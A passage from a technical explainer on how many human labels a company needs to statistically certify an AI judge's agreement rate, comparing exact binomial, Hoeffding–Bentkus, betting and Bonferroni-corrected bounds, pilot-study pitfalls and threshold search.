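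None of these failed trials need break the guarantee, which concerns the true error rate and not the rate in one test half.

Wang and colleagues also recommend the Hoeffding bound because it is faster to compute over many thresholds. The speed hardly matters for an AI judge, because the expense is in the labels and a laptop can compute a thousand binomial tails in less time than a person takes to read one pair of answers.

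### A shortcut that needs too few labels

The familiar normal approximation has the opposite fault. It adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the observed rate,

$$\hat r+z\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m},$$

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the labels and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. For 18 disagreements in 300 it gives 8.3%, a little under the exact 8.8%. With no disagreements σ̂ is zero, so the bound is 0% after any number of labels, even five.

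In simulations by Bates and colleagues, which repeated each setting a million times, this bound often fell short of its stated confidence when the true rate was small, unless the sample was large. AI judge evaluations usually have low disagreement rates and small samples, so this bound is a poor way for a company to save labels.

### Ratings and other graded losses

The exact test applies only when each label is a yes or a no. Some judges instead give a score, such as 1 to 5 for helpfulness. A natural loss is then the distance between the judge's score and a person's, divided by the largest possible distance. On a five-point scale, a judge that gives a 4 where the person gives a 5 has a loss of 0.25. The average loss among accepted items replaces the disagreement risk, and α is the highest average the company will allow. The loss can also be the share of annotators who disagree with a verdict,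 if the company doesn't want to reduce their labels to a majority vote.

Sums of such losses don't follow a binomial distribution, so the exact test's guarantee no longer holds. The Hoeffding–Bentkus guarantee does, because both parts of the bound hold for any independent losses between 0 and 1. The bound was designed for such losses, and here its factor of e brings a guarantee that the exact test lacks.

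The weakness of Hoeffding–Bentkus is that it uses only the average loss. Suppose the company has 300 accepted ratings. The judge matches the person on 228 of them and is one point off on the other 72. The average loss is 72 × 0.25 / 300 = 0.06, and Hoeffding–Bentkus gives the same 9.5% bound as for 18 outright disagreements in 300. But the variance of these losses is about 0.011, a fifth of the 0.056 in the agree/disagree case, so their average is a much more precise estimate.

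An older way of using the variance is the empirical Bernstein bound, which Bates and colleagues give as

$$\hat r+\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(m-1)} .$$

The middle term shrinks when the losses vary little. The last term doesn't depend on the variance, and it dominates in small samples. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) shows that below a certain sample size, this bound is looser than Hoeffding's whatever the variance. At 95% confidence, its condition works out to 42 accepted items or fewer. For the 300 ratings above, the last term is 2.9% and the whole bound is 10.6%, which is looser than Hoeffding–Bentkus and too high for a 10% limit.

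### Betting against a high risk

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found a sharper way to use the variance in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). Imagine a gambler who wants to discredit the claim that the average loss is R or more. She starts with one dollar. Before seeing each item she picks a stake ν between 0 and 1, and after seeing its loss L she multiplies her money by

$$1-\nu\,(L-R).$$

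A loss below R makes her richer and a loss above R makes her poorer. If the true average is exactly R, the game is fair, because the multiplier averages 1 whatever stake she picks. If the true average is higher, she tends to lose money. In either case, the chance that she ever multiplies her money by 1/δ is at most δ, by Ville's inequality. So if she turns one dollar into twenty, the company can rule out an average loss of R or more at 95% confidence. The upper confidence bound is the smallest R that she can rule out.

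With agree/disagree labels and R = 0.10, a gambler who always stakes 1 gains 10% on every agreement and loses 90% of her money on every disagreement. She reaches ten dollars, enough for 90% confidence, after 25 agreements in a row, compared with 22 for the exact test. One disagreement wipes out about 24 agreements' worth of gains, so with a real judge she should stake less. In the version that Bates and colleagues use, the stake depends on the variance of the losses seen so far:

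$$\nu_i=\min\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{m\,\hat\sigma_{i-1}^2}}\right\}.$$

Steady losses allow larger stakes, so the money grows faster. For the 300 ratings, the stake reaches 1 after about 40 items and the bound is about 7.6%, depending slightly on the order of the items.

| Bound | Upper bound on average loss, 300 ratings, observed average 0.06, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Plain Hoeffding | 0.131 |
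| Empirical Bernstein | 0.106 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 0.095 |
| Betting | about 0.076 |

Betting also lets the company stop early when labels arrive one at a time. Ville's inequality covers the whole game, so the company can check the total after every accepted label and stop as soon as it reaches 1/δ. With the exact test, the company has to fix the number of labels in advance, because checking after each one and stopping at the first pass would raise the chance of a false certificate above δ.

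Bates and colleagues compared the bounds on simulated losses, with samples of 100 to 10,000 and true averages of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. For graded losses, drawn from beta distributions with different amounts of spread, the betting bound was the tightest in every case. For 0/1 losses, it was about as tight as Hoeffding–Bentkus, but Hoeffding–Bentkus was the tightest on more of the individual samples, especially when the true rate or δ was small. Plain Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein were never the tightest on 0/1 samples. Bates and colleagues recommend the betting bound for graded losses and the exact binomial bound for 0/1 losses. The signal-classification simulation fits that advice, since the average bound on its yes/no errors was 0.143 with the exact method, 0.156 with betting and 0.187 with plain Hoeffding.

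Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that, with suitable stakes, a betting interval is never wider than Hoeffding's once the sample has at least 40 ln(2/δ) items, which is 148 at 95% confidence. How much narrower it is depends on the losses. If the judge is usually right but occasionally off by the full width of the scale, the losses are close to 0 or 1 and their variance is high, so betting gains little over Hoeffding. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a condition for when another variance-based bound beats Hoeffding for systems that abstain, and the condition correctly predicted the narrower bound in every case the paper lists.

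Bates and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a calibration set is large enough when the upper bound is within 10% of the true risk, for example 0.11 for a risk of 0.10. Judging from their simulations, that takes around 1,000 items for risks near 0.1, a few thousand for 0.01 and about 10,000 for 0.001. These are accepted items, so at 60% coverage, getting 1,000 of them takes nearly 1,700 labels. Certification doesn't require a bound this tight, though. A company whose judge has an average loss of 0.06 can certify a limit of 0.10 with a much looser one.

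A company can avoid graded losses if it only needs to know that the judge's rating is rarely more than one point from a person's. It can then count any larger difference as a disagreement and go back to the exact test. Certifying 99% agreement at 95% confidence takes 299 accepted items without a disagreement, and none of the 300 ratings in the example is more than one point off. The company has to choose this definition before it looks at the labels, and the certificate gives no bound on how often the judge is off by exactly one point.

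## How many labels give a good chance of passing at the coverage wanted?

The minimum of 22 accepted items certifies 90% agreement at 90% confidence only if the judge agrees with people on all 22. A judge with a true disagreement risk of 6% does so about a quarter of the time. The other three quarters of the time, the company has paid for labels but gets no certificate, even though the threshold meets the target.

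Power, which the guarantee doesn't cover, is the probability that the test certifies a threshold that truly meets its target. Having too few labels makes a company more likely to get no certificate, without making a false certificate more likely.

### From the test to a planning rule

The number of disagreements in a large enough sample roughly follows a normal curve, which turns the exact test into a formula. Write z(δ) for the number of standard errors that a normal quantity exceeds with probability δ, so z(0.10) is 1.28, z(0.05) is 1.64 and z(0.20) is 0.84. The test then passes roughly when the observed disagreement rate is at or below a cut-off:

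$$\hat r\;\le\;\alpha-z(\delta)\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{m}} .$$

The observed rate varies around the true risk r with a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/m). To pass with probability 1 − β, which is the power, the cut-off must lie z(β) of these standard errors above r:

$$\alpha-z(\delta)\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{m}}\;=\;r+z(\beta)\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{m}} .$$

Solving for m gives the planning formula:

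$$m\;\approx\;\frac{\Big[z(\delta)\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}+z(\beta)\sqrt{r(1-r)}\Big]^2}{(\alpha-r)^2},\qquad n=\frac{m}{c}.$$

The second step, dividing by coverage, applies when the company labels pairs drawn at random from all items. (Labelling only the pairs above a fixed threshold would avoid it.)

Engineers and medical researchers use the same formula. *Sample sizes required*, a page in the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, applies it to a production line where 10% of items are defective and the manager wants to detect a rise to 20%. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the rise, the manager has to inspect 102 items. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives the power of a test that uses human labels to show that a language model's failure rate is below a limit. Setting that power to 1 − β and solving for the sample size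 gives the formula above, with failures in place of disagreements.

For a 90% target at 90% confidence, with 80% power, the formula gives these counts:

| True disagreement r | Gap to the 10% limit | Accepted items m | Labels n at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 points | 40 | 80 |
| 4% | 6 points | 84 | 168 |
| 5% | 5 points | 129 | 258 |
| 6% | 4 points | 214 | 428 |
| 7% | 3 points | 399 | 798 |
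| 8% | 2 points | 939 | 1,878 |
| 9% | 1 point | 3,911 | 7,822 |

The company in the running example wanted 95% confidence and had 60% coverage at λ = 0.80. If the true risk at that threshold is 6%, the formula gives 301 accepted items, which at 60% coverage means about 500 labels. The company's 500 labels would then give it roughly a four in five chance of a certificate.

### Checking the formula against the exact test

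With 38 accepted items, the exact test at 90/90 allows one disagreement. If the true risk is 2%, the chance of at most one is

$$0.98^{38}+38(0.02)(0.98^{37})\approx0.464+0.360=0.824.$$

So 38 items give 82% power, and the formula's 40 was close. The formula is also close at higher risks. At 5% risk, the smallest sample with 80% power is 128 items, and the formula gives 129. At 6%, the smallest is 210, and the formula gives 214.

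Power rises and falls as the number of accepted items grows. With 37 items, the test allows no disagreements, and a judge with a 2% risk passes only 47% of the time. With 38, the test allows one disagreement, and power jumps to 82%. Each additional item is another chance to disagree with no increase in the allowance, so power falls to 73% at 51 items. At 52, the test allows two disagreements and power jumps to 91%. The best places to stop are therefore the counts at which the allowance goes up: 22, 38, 52, 65 and so on. A company can reach one of these counts exactly by drawing random pairs until that many clear the threshold.

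NIST gives a continuity correction for whole-number counts, which adds 1/(α − r) to the result. For a 2% risk, this raises the number of items from 40 to 52, which is more than the minimum but avoids the dip at 51.

The formula is inaccurate when the judge is very good. At a true risk of 1% it gives 28 items, which have 75% power, while the 22-item minimum has 80%. At zero risk it gives 15 items, which is too few to pass. JMP's *Power for One Sample Proportion*, a manual page for a statistics program, warns that a test's actual error rate can differ significantly from the stated one in small samples or for proportions near 0 or 1, and recommends the exact calculation. When the formula gives fewer than about 60 items, it is worth adding up the binomial probabilities instead.

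### The cost of a small gap

The gap α − r is squared in the denominator, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of labels. The increase in the table is a little larger, from 214 labels at a 4-point gap to 939 at a 2-point gap, because the numerator also grows as r approaches 10%.

*Determining sample size for progression criteria for pragmatic pilot RCTs* shows the same pattern in a table of sample sizes for pilot clinical trials. With 80% power and a 5% error rate, it takes 160 participants to tell a true rate of 50% from 40%, 42 to tell 60% from 40%, and 19 to tell 70% from 40%.

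Other choices usually matter less. Here is what happens to the 214 accepted items (r = 6%, 90/90, 80% power) when the company changes one thing at a time:

| Change | Accepted items |
|---|---|
| None | 214 |
| Power 90% instead of 80% | 297 |
| Confidence 95% instead of 90% | 301 |
| Confidence 99% instead of 90% | 504 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus instead of the exact test | about 340 |
| Plain Hoeffding instead of the exact test | about 1,010 |
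| True disagreement 8% instead of 6% | 939 |
| True disagreement 4% instead of 6% | 84 |
| Agreement target 85% instead of 90% | 54 |

Only using the plain Hoeffding bound adds as many labels as two more points of disagreement, and that bound isn't required for agree/disagree labels. Raising the confidence from 90% to 99% makes a false certificate ten times rarer and takes 2.4 times the labels. Two more points of disagreement add 2.5 times as many labels as that increase in confidence does, with no benefit to the company.

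So a company that can't afford the labels its plan requires should first try to widen the gap. A better judge or a better confidence score does this by lowering r at the same coverage. If 85% agreement is acceptable, about a quarter of the labels are enough.

Feng and colleagues likewise conclude that a very reliable model is easier to certify than a marginal one. Badshah and colleagues saw the effect in coverage when they recalibrated their judge with a stricter bound, to allow for having searched over many thresholds. Coverage barely fell on TriviaQA and PopQA, the easier question sets, but it fell a lot on NQ-Open and HotpotQA, where the observed error rate was already close to the limit.

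The same number of labels can certify very different shares of answers from different models. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, asked how many answers to questions about medical images a hospital could accept without review. They tested five open models that can read images, and had another language model label each answer right or wrong using reference answers. With about 1,000 labelled questions from the SLAKE benchmark and a 20% error limit, they could certify 48% to 55% of the answers from each of the three most accurate models, using the best confidence score for each. For the other two models, they could certify 5% and none. The first three models were right on 65% to 72% of all questions, and the other two on about half. More labels would not remove all of the difference, since a weak model may have few groups of answers with under 20% error.

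The same study gives an example of low power. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues required one certificate to cover all five models on SLAKE, their best score earned it in only two of five random draws of 500 questions. Two hospitals testing the same models with the same number of questions could therefore have got different results. On GMAI-MMBench, a larger benchmark, certificates became dependable only at 2,500 questions.

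### Coverage enters twice

For a fixed m, higher coverage reduces the total number of labels needed, m/c, because more of them count. But higher coverage requires a lower threshold, which admits less confident verdicts. This usually raises r and narrows the gap, which increases m.

Jung and colleagues measured this trade-off on Chatbot Arena with their chain of three judges. With a target of 85% agreement, the chain gave verdicts on 60.9% of pairs and agreed with people on 85.2% of them, on average. With an 80% target, coverage rose to 77.6% and agreement fell to 80.2%.

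To see which effect is larger, we can use a simple risk curve where the disagreement risk is a tenth of the coverage, so the risk is 3% when the judge accepts 30% of pairs and 6% when it accepts 60%. The target is again 90/90 with 80% power.

| Coverage c | True disagreement r | Accepted items m | Labels n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 40 | 200 |
| 30% | 3% | 57 | 190 |
| 40% | 4% | 84 | 210 |
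| 50% | 5% | 129 | 258 |
| 60% | 6% | 214 | 357 |
| 70% | 7% | 399 | 570 |
| 80% | 8% | 939 | 1,174 |
| 90% | 9% | 3,911 | 4,346 |

The cheapest threshold is at a little under 30% coverage. Algebra gives nearly the same answer. If r = bc and the numerator of the planning formula stays roughly constant, n is smallest when c(α − bc)² is largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\alpha-bc=2bc,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=bc=\frac{\alpha}{3}.$$

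The threshold that takes the fewest labels to certify has a disagreement risk of about a third of the limit α. The exact value is slightly lower because the numerator grows with r. With many scores, some disagreement remains even among the most confident verdicts, so the line starts at a floor r₀ instead of zero. The best threshold then has a risk a third of the way from r₀ to α.

The coverage that takes the fewest labels to certify isn't necessarily the most useful, though. With a million pairs to judge, 30% coverage leaves 700,000 for people or a stronger judge. On this curve, 167 more labels would raise coverage from 30% to 60% and settle another 300,000 pairs, which is well worth the extra labeling. The next 20 points of coverage would take another 817 labels, and the 10 after that more than 3,000. Where to stop depends on the cost of an abstention, but on any curve like this one the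 last few points below the limit take a very large number of labels.

If the observed rates in the running example were the true ones, certifying at 90/90 would take about 215 labels for λ = 0.95 and about 356 for λ = 0.80. No number of labels would certify λ = 0.60, where the disagreement is 11%.

### Guessing r and c from a pilot

The formula depends on r and c, and the company knows neither. Coverage, c, is easier to estimate because it requires no human labels. The judge can score a few thousand unlabelled pairs, and the share above the threshold estimates c. With 2,000 pairs, the standard error is about one percentage point.

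The risk can't be estimated from the scores in the same way. Jung and colleagues tried taking GPT-4's confidence at face value, accepting every verdict that scored at least 0.90 when the target was 90%. This met the target in 42% of random splits on TL;DR. On Chatbot Arena, a threshold of 0.85 met an 85% target in 0.1% of splits. A company therefore needs some human labels to estimate r. It usually gets them from a pilot, a small batch it labels before planning the main one.

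Small pilots are a shaky basis for the formula. Suppose the true risk is 6%, so that the right plan is 214 accepted items, and the company labels 100 pairs, of which 60 clear the threshold. The plan it ends up with depends on a handful of disagreements:

| Disagreements among 60 | Chance of this result | Estimated risk | Accepted items the formula gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 12% | under 2% | 35 or fewer |
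| 2 | 18% | 3.3% | 65 |
| 3 | 22% | 5.0% | 129 |
| 4 | 20% | 6.7% | 318 |
| 5 | 14% | 8.3% | 1,371 |
| 6 or more | 15% | 10% or more | no plan possible |

One more or one fewer disagreement in the pilot changes the planned number of labels by a factor of two to four. About one pilot in seven would lead the company to abandon a good threshold. Enlarging the pilot improves the estimate only slowly. Even with 214 accepted items, as many as the certificate itself needs, the estimate of a 6% risk has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points.

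Pilots that underestimate the risk do the most harm, because the company acts on them. If the true risk is 8%, a pilot has a 28% chance of showing 3 or fewer disagreements in 60. A company that sees 3 estimates the risk at 5%, labels enough pairs to get 129 accepted ones, and believes it has an 80% chance of passing. Its actual chance is 29%, because the test allows only 8 disagreements and the judge is expected to make about 10. The threshold does meet the 90% target, but showing this would take 939 accepted pairs.

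Selection makes such pilots more common, because companies keep the thresholds that did well in the pilot and drop the others. The estimates they plan from are therefore too low on average. Albers and Lakens (2018), in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, call a version of this effect "follow-up bias".

Depression screening has the same problem with cut-offs. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants and drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes. In each sample they picked the questionnaire score that best separated people with and without major depression, then measured its accuracy on the same people. This overstated the share of depressed people the questionnaire catches by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of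 100 and 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. An AI judge's disagreement rate is a different measure, so these figures don't apply to it, but an error of even two points would invalidate most of the plans above.

Some statisticians would leave the pilot's estimate out of the calculation. *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?* argues that the effect a clinical trial should be able to detect is mainly a matter of judgement, and that pilot estimates "may do more to mislead than to enlighten". This advice translates fairly well to an AI judge, although the company can choose only α, not r. The company can decide on the highest r at which it would want a good chance of a certificate, say 7%, and budget for 399 accepted items. The pilot then only has to show that 7% is plausible. If the true risk is 5%, the company will have labelled more items than it needed to, and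 its power will be well above 80%.

For the running example, with 300 accepted items and 95% confidence, the chance of passing is about 95% if the true risk is 5%, 80% if it is 6%, 56% if it is 7% and 30% if it is 8%. A few values like these are more informative than a single number from the formula. A company that still doesn't trust its guess of the true risk can use the betting test and keep labeling until it passes or runs out of money.

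### Why pilot labels don't count as fresh ones

A company that used its pilot labels to pick the threshold can't simply count them towards the certificate.

The extreme version is to pick a threshold and trust it on the same labels, without a test. Jung and colleagues tried this by choosing the lowest threshold at which the observed disagreement was under the limit. A threshold whose observed rate only just meets the limit has a true rate about as likely to be over the limit as under it. With GPT-4 as the judge, the chosen threshold met the target in 47.5% of splits on TL;DR and 54.4% on Chatbot Arena. In the medical study by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, thresholds picked this way exceeded the 20% error limit on the test questions in 409 of 778 cases, while certified thresholds exceeded it in 1 of 210.

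Running the exact test on pilot and new labels together is a subtler mistake. Suppose a threshold has a true risk of exactly 10%, and the company picks it because the pilot showed only 2 disagreements among 60 accepted pairs. At 90/90, a sample of 128 passes with at most 8 disagreements. If the company adds 68 new accepted pairs to the 60 from the pilot, the combined sample passes when the new pairs contain 6 or fewer disagreements. At a risk of 10%, this happens 47% of the time, although the company thinks it is allowing only a 10% chance of a false certificate. If it tests 128 new pairs alone, the chance is 9.7%, whatever the pilot showed.

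If the company had fixed both the threshold and the total number of labels before the pilot, it could have counted every label. When the true risk is 10%, a pilot with 2 or fewer errors in 60 labels happens about 5% of the time, and the test's 10% chance of a wrong pass already allows for that luck. It no longer does if the company chooses the threshold because its pilot went well.

Choosing a judge raises the same problem. Feng and colleagues recommend picking the judge on a separate set of labelled items or correcting the test for the number of options tried. The simple approach is to certify with new labels and not count those from the pilot. With a threshold at 50% coverage and a true risk of 6%, a company that uses 100 labels in a pilot still needs about 428 new ones for the certificate.

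## What does searching over many candidate thresholds cost?

The exact test assumes that the company fixed its threshold before looking at the labels. But the company would rather try many thresholds and keep the loosest one that passes, since that gives the most coverage. Each extra threshold it tries is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck and be kept.

### How a bad threshold passes

Suppose the confidence score is useless, and the judge's true disagreement risk is slightly over 10% at every threshold, so none should be certified for 90% agreement. The company tests six thresholds, each at 90% confidence. The thresholds accept 22, 38, 52, 65, 78 and 91 of the company's labelled pairs, so the exact test allows at most 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 disagreements, respectively. Each threshold alone has just under a 10% chance of passing.

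The first passes if there are no disagreements among its 22 pairs, which has probability 0.9²² ≈ 0.098. If it fails, the second can still pass, provided that exactly one of the first 22 pairs is a disagreement and none of the next 16 is:

$$22(0.1)(0.9^{21})\times 0.9^{16}\approx 0.045.$$

With two thresholds, the chance of a false certificate is therefore about 14%. For all six, the same calculation gives 23%, more than twice what the company meant to allow.

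Only thresholds that miss the target can be falsely certified, so searching among thresholds that all meet it adds no risk of a false certificate. But a company that wants as much coverage as possible will keep lowering the threshold until it reaches ones that narrowly miss the target.

The same problem arises when screening patients for a clinical trial. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (Sesia and Svetnik, 2025) considers a cancer trial that should enrol only patients with a low chance of an adverse event within three months. The paper points out that choosing the loosest cut-off whose one-threshold bound passes does not guarantee that the chance of error stays within δ. With L candidates, it could reach L times δ in the worst case. The chance of error was lower than that in the paper's experiments, but the shortcut still did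 not reliably keep it within δ.

### The Bonferroni correction

The standard fix is to test each of N thresholds at δ/N instead of δ. The chance that at least one bad threshold passes is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is at most N × δ/N = δ, however the thresholds are related. All N upper confidence bounds are also correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the company can look at all of them before choosing any threshold. *SIFT* (2026), a method for checking language models' written-out reasoning, certifies its thresholds this way, with an exact bound at δ/K for each of K candidates.

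Replacing δ with δ/N in the zero-disagreement formula gives

$$m=\left\lceil\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-\alpha)}\right\rceil ,$$

so the minimum grows with the logarithm of N. The table shows this minimum for 90/90. Its last column applies the planning formula to a judge with a true risk of 6%, for an 80% chance of passing at a given threshold.

| Thresholds N | Level for each | Minimum with no disagreements | Accepted items for 80% power, r = 6% |
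|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 22 | 214 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 36 | 388 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 44 | 504 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 66 | 794 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 88 | 1,082 |

Each tenfold increase in N, the number of candidate thresholds, adds 22 items to the minimum, but about 290 for the more realistic judge. For that judge, going from one threshold to a hundred nearly quadruples the labels needed, and half of that increase comes with the first ten thresholds.

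In the running example, the company looked at four thresholds at 95% confidence, so it has to test each at the 0.0125 level. The p-value at λ = 0.80 was 0.0097, so the company can certify that threshold even if it chose the row after seeing the whole table. The threshold would still pass with five candidates, but not with six. With a hundred candidates, each tested at 0.0005, it would pass only with 13 or fewer disagreements among the 300 accepted pairs, and the company saw 18.

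The correction can also rule out a certificate before anyone looks at the results. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to judge answers to mathematics problems. Its rule for accepting a verdict has three cut-offs, chosen by searching a grid of 125 combinations. Dividing δ = 0.05 equally among them leaves 0.0004 for each. With 151 calibration problems and an error limit of 15%, the corrected search certified nothing in any of 20 random partitions of the data.

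The zero-disagreement formula explains why. At a level of 0.0004 and a 15% limit, a combination needs at least 49 accepted problems with no errors, but the system accepted only roughly 32 of 151 (about 21%). At the full level of 0.05, the minimum is 19. When Bourigault and colleagues chose the cut-offs on separate data and tested a single combination at that level, 12 of the 20 partitions produced a certificate. With a better tool for translating problems into Lean, the corrected search passed in 17 of 20 partitions and accepted about 48% of problems.

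### Why the correction is wasteful for thresholds

Bonferroni allows for the worst case, in which no two thresholds pass by luck at the same time. Thresholds on one confidence score are far from that case because they are nested. The 38 pairs accepted by the second threshold above include all 22 accepted by the first. If those 22 contain several disagreements, the same disagreements count against the second threshold, which will probably fail too. In the example, the six separate chances add up to 59%, but the true chance of a false certificate was 23%.

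By a similar calculation, the company could test six nested thresholds at about 4% each and keep the overall chance of error near 10%. Bonferroni would test each at 1.7%, which requires 39 accepted items with no disagreements instead of 31. The 4% level isn't safe in general because it assumes that the true risk is the same at all six thresholds, and the company doesn't know that.

One alternative is a bound that holds for every possible threshold simultaneously. The best-known starting point is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits how far an observed distribution can stray from the true one at any point. *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to A/B-testing and best-arm identification* (2019) develops bounds of this type so that an experimenter can choose which quantile to estimate after seeing the data. Applied to a judge, the inequality concerns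 the share of all items that are both accepted and disagreements. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every threshold at once, the true share is no more than

$$\frac{k}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Dividing this by the coverage gives a bound on the disagreement risk. In the running example, 18/500 is 3.6%. Adding the margin of 5.5 points gives 9.1%, and dividing by the coverage of 0.60 gives a bound of 15.1%.

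| Bound at 95% confidence, 18 disagreements in 300 accepted | Upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|
| Exact, one threshold fixed in advance | 8.8% |
| Exact with Bonferroni, 4 thresholds | 9.8% |
| Exact with Bonferroni, 100 thresholds | 11.8% |
| Exact with Bonferroni, 500 thresholds | 12.7% |
| DKW, all thresholds (coverage taken as known) | 15.1% |

So the bound designed for all thresholds is looser than Bonferroni with the exact test, even when Bonferroni corrects for all 500 thresholds that the calibration set can distinguish. The first bound has the same margin as plain Hoeffding for 500 labels, and dividing by coverage enlarges it. Bonferroni is a crude correction, but the exact test gives a very sharp bound, and at low disagreement rates that sharpness matters more than the crude correction.

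Sesia and Svetnik recommend the multiplier bootstrap, which uses simulation to estimate how the observed risks at neighbouring thresholds are correlated. Its bounds can be much tighter than Bonferroni's, but they rely on a large-sample approximation, so they are a poor fit for a company with a few hundred labels and a handful of disagreements.

A simpler way to save labels is to try fewer thresholds. Lowering the threshold adds pairs one at a time, much as a sample grows, and statisticians have studied how to check a growing sample repeatedly. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that correcting for a check at every sample size t adds a term in log t, while the best possible method adds only a term in log log t. Checking only each time the sample doubles is enough to achieve the smaller term.

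The result doesn't carry over completely, because the quantity being estimated stays the same as a sample grows, but the disagreement risk changes with the threshold. A bound at one threshold is therefore little guide to the risk at a looser one, though the spacing still makes sense. With 500 labels, the company could use unlabelled pairs to find thresholds that accept about 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 pairs. At 90/90, the zero-disagreement minimum is 38 for these five thresholds, compared with 81 for all 500. The company may lose coverage, because it may have to settle for the threshold that accepts 200 pairs when one that accepts 350 would have passed.

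### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, finds the threshold by binary search. With n labelled items, it tests only about log₂ n thresholds and divides δ by that number instead of by n.

With the company's 500 pairs it would go like this:

1. Sort the pairs by confidence. Since log₂ 500 is just under 9, there will be nine tests, each at 0.05/9 ≈ 0.0056.
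2. Test the threshold that accepts the most confident half, 250 pairs. If 13 of them are disagreements, the p-value is 0.0046 and the threshold passes.
3. Because it passed, try a looser one, halfway to accepting everything. This accepts 375 pairs. With 36 disagreements, 9.6%, it fails.
4. Try halfway between the last pass and the last failure, at 312 pairs, and continue in the same way. After nine tests the range has shrunk to about one pair.

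With nine tests at 90/90, certifying a threshold takes at least 43 accepted items, even if the judge and the human labels never disagree. That is roughly half the number required with a Bonferroni correction for all 500 thresholds. With 5,000 labels, the search takes 13 tests and the minimum rises only to 47.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Geifman and El-Yaniv's paper noticed this minimum. With 500 labelled images and their setting of δ = 0.001, the bound can't go below 1.8% even if the classifier makes no errors, so asking for a lower limit always produces a classifier that rejects nearly everything. The same reviewer doubted that the bound was needed and suggested choosing the threshold by its observed error, because overfitting seemed unlikely with 5,000 examples. Jung and colleagues later tried this method with 500 labels, and it missed the target about half the time.

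The algorithm as printed returns the last threshold it tried and that threshold's bound, even if the threshold did not pass. The bound may then be above the limit the user asked for. A company should instead keep the last threshold that passed.

### Does dividing by log₂ n cover a search steered by the labels?

The proof in Geifman and El-Yaniv treats each threshold in the search as fixed, applies the exact bound at δ/k, where k is the number of tests, and adds up the k chances of error. But only the first threshold is fixed in advance. The second depends on whether the first passed, which depends on the human labels. The third can be any of four thresholds, the fourth any of eight, and over nine tests the search could reach almost all 500. Adding up the chances of error for only the nine thresholds tested doesn't obviously account for the others the search could have reached.

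Dividing δ by k is still enough if the true risk never falls as coverage rises. The stricter thresholds then meet the target and the looser ones miss it. If a threshold that meets the target fails its test, the search moves to stricter thresholds and stays there. Those all meet the target, so no false certificate can follow. A false certificate is therefore possible only if every test gives the correct result until a threshold that misses the target passes. Up to that point, the search follows the route it would take if every result were correct. That route doesn't depend on the labels and contains at most k thresholds, so the chance that one that misses the target passes is at most k times δ/k, which is δ.

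The argument no longer holds if the risk sometimes falls as coverage rises. When a good threshold fails, the search may move to stricter thresholds that are bad, and the labels then determine which bad thresholds are tested. This is a realistic possibility, because Jin and colleagues, and Li and colleagues, found judges whose agreement doesn't always rise with confidence. The error rate may still stay within δ in such cases, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. A company that doubts its confidence score can instead use Bonferroni over a short list of thresholds, which doesn't need the assumption about risk.

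Researchers still use the algorithm with the original division, for example to decide when to trust a model that identifies molecules from mass spectra (*When should we trust the annotation?*, 2026).

### The original coverage results

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the search on image classifiers with δ = 0.001. They calibrated on about 5,000 images for the two CIFAR sets and about 25,000 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and measured the results on an equal number of other images. These are some of their results:

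| Images and network | Error limit | Coverage on test images | Error on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), VGG-16 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), VGG-16 | 5% | 44.5% | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 20% | 77.8% | 18.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5% | 48.8% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 20% | 86.8% | 19.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, five guesses allowed | 2% | 59.4% | 1.9% |

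The test error stayed under the limit every time, but it was suspiciously close for a guarantee with 99.9% confidence and a further division of δ. The published bounds also don't seem to match the published formula. In the first row, the calibration images contained about 31 errors among some 3,900 accepted. With δ divided over 13 tests, the formula gives an upper bound of about 1.5%, but the paper reports 0.99%. Even the undivided δ gives 1.3%. In the last row, the formula gives about 2.3%, while the paper reports 2.0%. At 99.9% confidence, these calibration sets therefore probably supported less coverage than the table shows, including for the well-known claim of 1% error on CIFAR-10.

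### A current case with a million candidates

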